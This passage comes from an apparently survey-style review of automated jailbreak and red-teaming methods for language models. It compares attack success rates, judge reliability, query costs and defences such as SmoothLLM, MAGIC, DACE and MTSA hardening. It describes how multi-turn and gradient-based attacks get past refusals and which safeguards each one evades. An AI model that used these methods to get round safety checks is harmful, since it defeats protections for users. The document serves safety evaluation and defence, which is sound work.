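To check the judge, three of the DialTree paper's authors rated 132 pairs of prompts and replies from 30 conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 74.7%. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

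κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.747 means that the raters and the judge agreed on 87% of the pairs. This is good agreement, but the raters weren't independent of the project, and one overall figure doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate for all nine attacks. The judge could wrongly count more successes for an attack whose replies look harmful but contain little of use.

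### The same conversations under several judges

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much a score depends on the judge. It contains 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. The scripts have two to six turns and don't change in response to the target's replies, so MultiBreak compares sets of prompts rather than attack methods. The next table gives ASR@1 in percent for the same scripts under four automatic judges.

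| Target | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | GPT-OSS-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3 | 26.6 | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 75.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 63.0 | 58.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 67.7 | 69.6 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8 | 80.4 | 68.0 | 59.3 |

The DeepSeek model is the easiest of the five to jailbreak when Llama Guard is the judge and the hardest when GPT-4o-mini is. MultiBreak's lead over older collections also depends on the judge. On the DeepSeek model, it leads the next best set by 54 points with Llama Guard, the figure in the paper's abstract, and by 3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

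Song and colleagues compared two of the judges with human ratings. (The paper's text identifies the GPT judge as GPT-4o-mini, while the caption of the human evaluation names GPT-4.1-mini.)

| Target | Llama Guard, agreement | Llama Guard, kappa | GPT judge, agreement | GPT judge, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.2% | 0.145 | 13.4% | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0.124 | 14.1% | −0.002 |
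| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 0.827 | 45.6% | 0.147 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 77.9% | 0.526 | 88.6% | 0.738 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 0.338 | 91.3% | 0.536 |

Llama Guard agreed with people more often than the GPT judge did on the three open models, but less often on the two commercial ones. A judge validated on one target model may therefore be unreliable on another.

The DeepSeek row also shows why agreement needs a correction for chance. Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% of replies, but its kappa of 0.145 implies that chance would have produced 73%. Song and colleagues report that it wrongly marked 60% of the harmless DeepSeek replies as harmful, though there can't have been many harmless replies. The GPT judge had no false positives on this model, so it agreed with people on every harmless reply, yet it agreed with them on only 13.4% of all replies. People must therefore have rated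 at least 86.6% of the sample harmful. The GPT judge missed nearly all of those harmful replies, so a judge that reports fewer successes isn't necessarily more accurate.

Agreement between judges also varies by subject. For replies from the DeepSeek model, Qwen3Guard's agreement with the GPT judge was 91% on financial theft and economic crimes but 22% on unlicensed legal or governance advice. The same attack could therefore have different success rates on two goal sets with different mixes of subjects, even with the same judge.

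The number of attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. With one attempt against Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the human-written attacks in MHJ succeeded more often than the template-based RedQueen (67.8% against 38.3%). With ten attempts and the same prompts, target and judge, RedQueen was ahead by 89.0% to 82.9%.

### Short replies, borrowed gradients and different attackers

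The DialTree tests cut off most targets' replies after 150 tokens, or roughly 110 English words, while the Jailbreak-R1 tests allowed 512 tokens. A target that begins with a long preamble may reach the limit before it writes anything harmful. A short limit could therefore lower success rates more for attacks that ask for a story or a long document than for attacks that ask for one detail at a time.

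Guo and colleagues raised the reply limit to 1,200 tokens for o3-mini and Grok-4, because these models use part of it for reasoning before they answer. If short replies seriously handicap single-turn attacks, those attacks might do relatively well on these two targets. On Grok-4, the single-turn attacks Jailbreak-R1, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo all beat the multi-turn attacks MTSA, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. On o3-mini, only AutoDAN-Turbo beat all three. These scores don't show how much the limit matters, and testing that directly would require repeating some attacks with longer replies.

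GCG's average combines direct attacks on the six open targets with attacks on the six closed ones that presumably used transferred strings. GCG beat Jailbreak-R1 on the open targets but fell behind across all twelve.

An attack's success rate also depends on the ability of the model that writes its prompts. When Guo and colleagues trained DialTree with a three-billion-parameter attacker instead of the usual eight-billion-parameter one, its average success rate on three targets fell from 78.5% to 64.5%. That 14-point drop is larger than the gap between PAIR and TAP, or between TAP and MTSA, in the common test. An attack that uses a large commercial model may therefore beat one that uses a small model for reasons unrelated to dialogue history, attacker training or tree search.

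ASR@1 doesn't equalise effort either, because one attempt can be a single prompt from Jailbreak-R1, a five-turn conversation from DialTree or dozens of queries from TAP.

### MT-JailBench's controlled comparison

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to remove some of these differences. Its five interchangeable parts are the judge, the overall strategy, the method of writing prompts, the method of rewriting failed ones, and the rules for continuing, retrying, restarting or stopping.

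They tested Crescendo, which steers a conversation gradually towards the goal, along with Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker (another name for ActorAttack). They ran each attack on 159 HarmBench goals, first with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then ran it with a common limit of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a rule that counts a success only if three judges all record one. The next table gives their results in percent, averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama-3 models.

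| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 32.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| X-Teaming | 77.8 | 54.5 | 62.3 | 45.8 |
| Crescendo | 57.9 | 58.8 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 16.7 |

Under the original conditions, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door scored well above Crescendo. With a common judge and a limit on exchanges, Crescendo came first and Foot-in-the-Door fell to fourth. Foot-in-the-Door's high score had depended almost entirely on its own judge. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost more from the limit on exchanges, because both normally start again with a new plan when one fails.

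The three-judge rule may undercount some attacks' successes. An attack stops when its own judge reports a success, so an attack with a lenient judge may stop before it gets a reply that would satisfy the other judges. With a stricter judge, Foot-in-the-Door might have continued and done better. Because all three judges must agree, a single judge's mistake can also remove a real success. MultiBreak's human ratings show that such mistakes can be very common.

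The choice of budget can also favour some attacks over others. A limit of ten exchanges suits Crescendo, which gains nothing from more, but disadvantages attacks designed to restart. Reporting success rates at several budgets would show how quickly an attack succeeds and how high its success rate can eventually get.

The result most relevant to the four properties is that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used the conversation history to write each prompt. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which work this way, came first and second with both controls. The other three attacks plan their prompts in advance, although they can revise them after a failure. All five use a target that remembers the conversation and an attacker without special training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only Crescendo's method of writing prompts, success fell substantially. They suggest that writing prompts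 during the conversation makes better use of the target's replies.

Replacing Crescendo's way of writing prompts while keeping its other parts gives better evidence than comparing complete attacks, but the replacement methods also differ in their instructions and strategies. Crescendo's other parts may suit its own way of writing prompts, so starting from another attack could give a different result.

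### Results on newer targets

Most of the target models in these comparisons are now old. MT-JailBench also includes newer ones, on which Zhang and colleagues tested Crescendo, X-Teaming and CrescendoX. CrescendoX combines Crescendo's prompt writing with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting and retrying. These scores, in percent, use a common budget and a five-point judge.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
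|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9 | 40.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7 | 62.3 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5 | 39.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.5 | 47.8 | 73.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42.1 | 37.7 | 56.0 |

X-Teaming beat Crescendo on 8 of the 21 targets in the full test and lost on 13. A study with only three or four targets could easily have found either one to be better. CrescendoX beat both of its sources on 19 targets, all but the two Claude models in the table. Zhang and colleagues point out that scores for commercial models may also reflect filters and monitoring around the model.

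None of the six main attacks appears in MT-JailBench. The DACE paper's 2026 results for PAIR and TAP come from tests on small open models released in 2024, and the SEMA-Auto tests on GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra compare it with other multi-turn attacks. The ranking of attacks in the DialTree tests may therefore not hold for current models.

### What a fair test of one property would hold fixed

To measure the effect of one property, such as tree search, a test has to compare two versions of the same attack that differ only in that property. Both versions need the same goals, attacker model, target model version, system instructions, reply length limit and total number of queries. One judge can guide the attack, but a different one should score the final replies for both versions. People should also check a sample from each.

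| Property | With the property | Without it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's history | The attacker receives earlier prompts and replies | The attacker receives only the goal | Without history, the attacker may repeat itself unless its output is random enough |
| Target's history | All prompts go into one conversation | Each prompt opens a new conversation | Prompts must suit the target's memory, or those that refer back will make no sense |
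| Training | The trained weights | The weights that training started from | The starting model may refuse to write attacks, and training uses queries in advance |
| Search | Several continuations grow from one point, and a rule selects among them | The same number of queries goes into separate chains | Branches share their early steps, so equal queries don't give equal numbers of complete attempts |

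Guo and colleagues report that DialTree's attacker often refused to write attack prompts before its supervised training. Comparing the trained attacker with the starting model would therefore partly measure the removal of refusals, not the learning of better attacks. Including a version trained only enough to stop the refusals would help separate the two effects.

Selection can also make a comparison unfair. Song and colleagues compared MultiBreak's scripts with single prompts that another model wrote for the same goals. The scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as they got longer. But MultiBreak contains only scripts that had already succeeded in testing. A fair comparison would have put the single prompts through the same selection.

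Changing one property at a time may still miss effects that depend on a combination of properties. In the R³ experiments, for example, a test of the attacker's memory that left the refusals in the target's input would have made memory look useless. Testing all four combinations of two properties avoids this mistake but requires four test conditions instead of the two in a single comparison.

Detecting small differences also requires more goals than these studies use. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a test with independent samples needs about 1,100 goals for each version. Using the same goals for both versions reduces this number, but a test of 200 goals on one target will often miss a difference the size of the one between PAIR and TAP in the common test. MultiBreak's 2,665 distinct requests would be enough, though the attacks would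 have to write their own prompts for them. Comparisons of trained attackers also need several training runs, because DialTree's results varied between runs.

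## What each design costs and what it is good for in safety testing

An attack uses some resources on every goal and others before the first goal, to train an attacker or fill a strategy library. Papers mostly report the resources used per goal, and they measure them in different units.

### Costs per goal

The DialTree paper counts the queries each attack sent to the target. PAIR and TAP used about 40 per goal, Jailbreak-R1 used 4.8 and DialTree used 2.8. The Jailbreak-R1 paper counts attempts per successful jailbreak, with a maximum of five, so its figures aren't directly comparable with DialTree's. They are much closer together, at 2.34 for PAIR, 2.42 for TAP and 2.05 for Jailbreak-R1.

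One attempt with PAIR is a complete run of many queries, while one attempt with Jailbreak-R1 is a single prompt. Suppose PAIR fails to get the codeword in a run of 20 queries, then gets it on the last query of a second run of 20. It has used two attempts and 40 queries. If Jailbreak-R1 gets the codeword with its second prompt, it has also used two attempts, but only two queries.

AutoRedTeamer, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a third unit, the total number of calls to all language models, including the attacker. It also reports running times for 240 HarmBench prompts against Llama-3.1-70B.

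| Unit | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | Jailbreak-R1 | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target per goal (DialTree tests) | about 40 | about 40 | n/a | 4.8 | n/a |
| Attempts per success (Jailbreak-R1 paper) | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.60 | 2.05 | n/a |
| All model calls per test case (AutoRedTeamer paper) | 25–27 | 632–762 | 3–258 | n/a | 9–16 |
| Minutes per prompt (AutoRedTeamer paper) | 0.4 | 1.6 | n/a | n/a | 1.1 |

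TAP's figures are about the same as PAIR's in the first two rows and at least 25 times as high in the third. The gap in the third row is partly due to TAP's off-topic check, which adds a call for every prompt TAP writes. The budgets probably differed too. If PAIR makes three calls per query (to the attacker, the target and the judge), its 26 calls come to fewer than nine queries, far below the 40 in the DialTree tests.

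The number of calls is also a poor guide to running time. Against Llama-3.1-70B, TAP made 29 times as many calls as PAIR but took about four times as long (6 hours 14 minutes against 1 hour 36 minutes). Calls at the same level of a tree don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, which may explain the difference. AutoRedTeamer made about half as many calls as PAIR but took almost three times as long.

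Guo and colleagues put the price of X-Teaming at about $79.80 per target, with up to five attempts per goal. For 200 goals, that is about 40 cents each, excluding charges for using the target. Most of the cost comes from running several models at once. DialTree's attacker is a single eight-billion-parameter model that testers can run themselves, which avoids these charges but still requires hardware.

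### How long training takes to pay for itself

DialTree needs few queries per goal because it has already used many in training. Guo and colleagues trained it on 500 goals for ten passes, with one tree per goal in each pass, or 5,000 trees in total. A full tree takes 116 to 340 queries, depending on when pruning happens, so training used at most 0.58 to 1.7 million queries.

Once trained, DialTree uses about 37 fewer queries per goal than PAIR or TAP (2.8 versus 40). If all queries are weighted equally, the savings would offset the training queries after roughly 16,000 to 46,000 goals. That is 80 to 230 runs of a 200-goal benchmark, more than most testers will need.

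However, the training queries went to Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model running locally, while the saved queries would have gone to the model under test. The compute needed to generate a token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. If the model under test has 70 billion parameters, each saved query would have used about as much compute as 70 training queries, and the compute saved equals the compute used in training after some 220 to 650 goals. A commercial provider may also limit the number of queries or block an account that sends too many harmful ones, which can't happen with a local model.

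This estimate leaves out the attacker's own computation, which is probably larger than the training target's. The attacker has eight times as many parameters and writes up to 256 tokens per turn. Its weights also have to be updated, for which Guo and colleagues used eight data-centre graphics processors. However, counting only queries per goal ignores DialTree's higher success rate. On the ten targets with published query counts, PAIR succeeded on about 21% of goals and DialTree on 85%, so PAIR needed around 195 queries per success and DialTree 3.3. Even with all queries counted equally, DialTree makes up for its training queries after about 3,000 to 9,000 successes.

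Jailbreak-R1 needed far fewer training queries. In the training stage that involves a target model, Guo and colleagues made one pass over about 5,000 goals with six prompts for each, or about 30,000 queries. Jailbreak-R1 then uses 35 fewer queries per goal than PAIR, which offsets the training queries after about 850 goals. Guo and colleagues still list slow training and high resource use as limitations, because several other models have to supply the rewards.

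Whether a strategy library reduces the total number of calls depends on the attack it replaces. Zhou and colleagues count about 60,000 calls that AutoDAN-Turbo makes in advance, and then 8 per test case on Llama-3.1-70B. Its total falls below TAP's after 80 test cases, but takes more than 3,000 to fall below PAIR's. On Claude-3.5-Sonnet, AutoDAN-Turbo makes 258 calls per test case and PAIR makes 25, so AutoDAN-Turbo uses more calls than PAIR however many test cases are run.

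### Choosing an attack for a testing purpose

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has to assume that attackers will have its gradients, so the developer should test it with GCG, but not with GCG alone. In the DACE experiments, Yu and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on an average of 36.4% of goals across three open models, while AutoDAN-Turbo, which needs only the model's replies, succeeded on 71.3%. The developer should also train an attacker on the model itself, since SEMA-Auto did far better against GPT-oss-120B when trained on it than when trained on an older model. Anyone with the weights can do worse by retraining the model to stop refusing, and none of these attacks measures how easy that is.

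PAIR suits a quick check of a new model because it needs no preparation and took under half a minute per prompt in Zhou and colleagues' tests. An attacker that someone else has already trained is even faster, if the tester can get one. The code for Jailbreak-R1 and MTSA is public, but Guo and colleagues offer DialTree's trained attackers only to verified safety researchers who request them. A quick check can reveal a weakness, but a low success rate from an attacker trained on older models is little evidence that a new model is safe, as SEMA-Auto's transfer results show.

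Finding many types of failure requires varied goals as well as varied prompts. Most of these attacks start from a list of human-written goals, but AutoRedTeamer can start from only the name of a risk category. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 314 categories from a taxonomy based on government regulations and company policies. On Llama-3-8B, its test cases succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed set of human-curated prompts covering the same categories. Much of this gap comes from refinement, because AutoRedTeamer revises its prompts over several rounds and the fixed set doesn't change. Its prompts were also about as varied in meaning as the human ones and more varied than PAIR's, which is more relevant to coverage than the success rate.

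Regression tests, which check whether an update has reopened an old weakness, need prompts that stay the same. PAIR, TAP and DialTree write new prompts on every run, so a change in the score could come from the attack rather than the model. Testers can avoid this problem by reusing prompts that worked before, GCG strings or the fixed scripts in MultiBreak. These become less useful once a developer has trained on them, because the model may have learned to refuse only those prompts. A tester could therefore run a fixed set after every update and an adaptive attack less often.

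If an assistant holds long conversations, testing it only with PAIR, TAP or Jailbreak-R1 leaves out the main way people use it. MTSA, X-Teaming and DialTree suit such an assistant better, but their conversations are short. None of these attacks was built to test how an assistant behaves after fifty turns.

### Which safeguards each attack tests

GCG tests whether a system can recognise unnatural text, for instance with a perplexity filter. Randomly changing characters can also break GCG's strings. PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and Jailbreak-R1 write readable prompts that contain the whole request, so they test whether a check on single prompts can recognise a harmful goal in unfamiliar wording. In the Jailbreak-R1 paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that safety classifiers easily detect its attacks.

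A safeguard that looks effective against one type of attack can do little against another. The next table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three open models for which Yu and colleagues report results. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the target's answers to them. Self-Eval has a language model check for harm. MAGIC and DACE change the target's weights through training.

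| Protection | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 37.8 | 53.1 | 71.3 |
| Self-Eval | 21.6 | 27.9 | 39.6 | 72.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 16.4 | 27.9 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| MAGIC | 15.8 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| DACE | 6.7 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 29.5 |

SmoothLLM stops more than half of GCG's attacks but hardly changes TAP's success rate, so a developer who tested it only with GCG would overestimate its protection. Self-Eval lowers the success rates of GCG, TAP and the other attack listed before AutoDAN-Turbo, but AutoDAN-Turbo's rate rose on two of the three models. Only the trained defences help substantially against all four attacks. In general, external filters on prompts and replies lower success rates but don't remove the risk.

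Testing a check that reads whole conversations requires a multi-turn attack such as MTSA, ActorAttack, X-Teaming or DialTree. Such a check can catch a request spread over several prompts, but it has more text to process and more chances to raise a false alarm.

Some detectors use a model's gradients to recognise unsafe requests. Sheta and colleagues (2026) examine whether the signal found in a single unsafe prompt persists when the request is part of a dialogue. Such a detector needs that model's weights, so a provider can run one on its own model but an outside company with only chat access can't. Testing these detectors requires multi-turn attacks, because success on isolated prompts doesn't show that the signal persists in a conversation.

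### How MTSA hardens its target

To train MTSA's target, Guo and colleagues sample 600 harmful goals in each round, along with 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the target useful.

As with the attacker's prompts, MTSA compares two replies from the same point, r and r′, by how the conversation ends after each. In the first round, one of them is a safer rewrite of a harmful reply. A reward model scores both endings for safety and helpfulness. Training minimises

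L = ((1/η) [log(π_new(r | s) / π_old(r | s)) − log(π_new(r′ | s) / π_old(r′ | s))] − [R − R′])²

Here s is the conversation so far, π_old and π_new are the target before and after the update, R and R′ are the rewards for the two endings, and η controls the size of the change. Unlike DPO's loss, this one depends on how much better one reply is than the other.

In the codeword example, suppose the attacker asks what the target likes to cook. Reply r is about soup, and the conversation ends safely with a reward of 0.9. Reply r′ mentions quince jam, the target says the codeword three turns later, and the reward is 0.2. With η = 1, the loss is zero when the first bracket equals 0.7, the difference between the two rewards. The probability of the soup reply relative to the jam reply has then roughly doubled (e^0.7 ≈ 2). The target can therefore learn to avoid a reply that looks harmless at the time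 but leads to a failure later.

The following results are for Zephyr-7B-beta. Attack results are percentages, and the first row uses MTSA's own attacker from the third round.

| Measure | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of MTSA's attacker | 74.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| Success of ActorAttack | 43.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Success of RedQueen | 57.5 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 19.5 |
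| MT-Bench (usefulness, higher is better) | 6.76 | 6.72 | 6.74 | 6.78 |
| AlpacaEval (usefulness, higher is better) | 78.35 | 77.95 | 78.52 | 77.45 |
| XSTest (wrong refusals, lower is better) | 0.283 | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.231 |

The target was trained against earlier versions of MTSA's attacker, so the first row could reflect familiarity with that attacker. ActorAttack and RedQueen are better tests because they were not used in training, and their success rates fell by about as much, by 71% and 66%. The target's usefulness barely changed. MART and HARM are earlier methods that also train an attacker and a target together. After three rounds, MTSA's attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time against the model trained with MART and 52.5% against the one trained with HARM, and both methods made the model less useful.

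The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. The XSTest scores show fewer wrong refusals after training, but in the paper's text Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase in the over-denial rate, which they call modest. The two results may come from different measurements, but the paper doesn't reconcile them, so it is uncertain whether the target became safer without refusing more harmless requests.

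The table also doesn't show how the hardened target would perform against an attacker trained specifically on it. Such training greatly increased SEMA-Auto's success rates, so the final 23.5% is better evidence of resistance to existing attacks than to attackers that can adapt.

Hardening the target this way uses 2,158 tokens, compared with 1,792 for training only on the last turn of a conversation, an increase of 20.4%. Guo and colleagues report 16.96%, but they appear to have divided the difference by the new total instead of the original one.

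### DACE as a defence

DACE trains both its attacker and its defender on single prompts. Yu and colleagues designed it to stop the attacker from settling on a few strategies and the defender from forgetting old attacks.

To keep the attacker varied, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, which gives 120 cells. The attacker earns a bonus for making the archive of attacks more even across the grid:

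bonus = max(0, (H_after − H_before) / largest possible increase in H)

H is the entropy of the archive, which is highest when every cell contains the same number of attacks. If the archive has two cells, one with three attacks and the other with one, adding an attack to the smaller cell raises H from 0.56 to 0.67. This is the largest possible increase, so the bonus is 1. Adding it to the larger cell lowers H to 0.50 and earns no bonus. Rewording an old attack doesn't help, because the new version belongs in the same cell. But the attacker chooses the cell label for each attack, so the method depends on those labels being accurate. Yu and colleagues audited them afterwards.

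The defender trains on both new attacks and old ones from the archive to prevent forgetting. DACE draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates for each stored attack and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks that still work but sometimes brings back one with few recorded trials. The defender also loses reward when it refuses a harmless prompt, so refusing everything isn't a good policy.

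Training cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts against Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 6.8%. The model answered 94.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts both before and after training. The other two models answered slightly fewer of these after training, with Qwen2.5-14B falling from 93.6% to 92.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 90.8% to 89.4%. Scores for knowledge and instruction following changed little. The same safety classifier provided the training reward and the WildJailbreak scores, but DACE also outperformed MAGIC in the tests of automated attacks above, where GPT-4o was the judge.

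The experiments also show why developers shouldn't judge a defence by the attacker it trained with. MAGIC's attacker had become weak after 300 training steps, so its 3.8% success rate against its own defender overstates the strength of the defence. It averaged 14.3% on four models it hadn't trained against, compared with 33.5% for the same attacker model before any attack training and 67.7% for DACE's attacker. Against MAGIC's defender, the untrained model succeeded on 10.5% of prompts and DACE's attacker on 16.3%.

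DACE's protection carries over only partly to conversations. Yu and colleagues ran X-Teaming against Qwen2.5-7B and counted a goal as achieved if any of ten strategies worked. DACE lowered the success rate from 94.9% to 79.1%, and the share of individual strategies that worked from 50.7% to 37.5%. MTSA, which trains its target on whole conversations, cut the success of two unfamiliar multi-turn attacks by about two thirds. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models, attacks and number of tries differ, but they suggest that safety training for a conversational assistant should include conversations.
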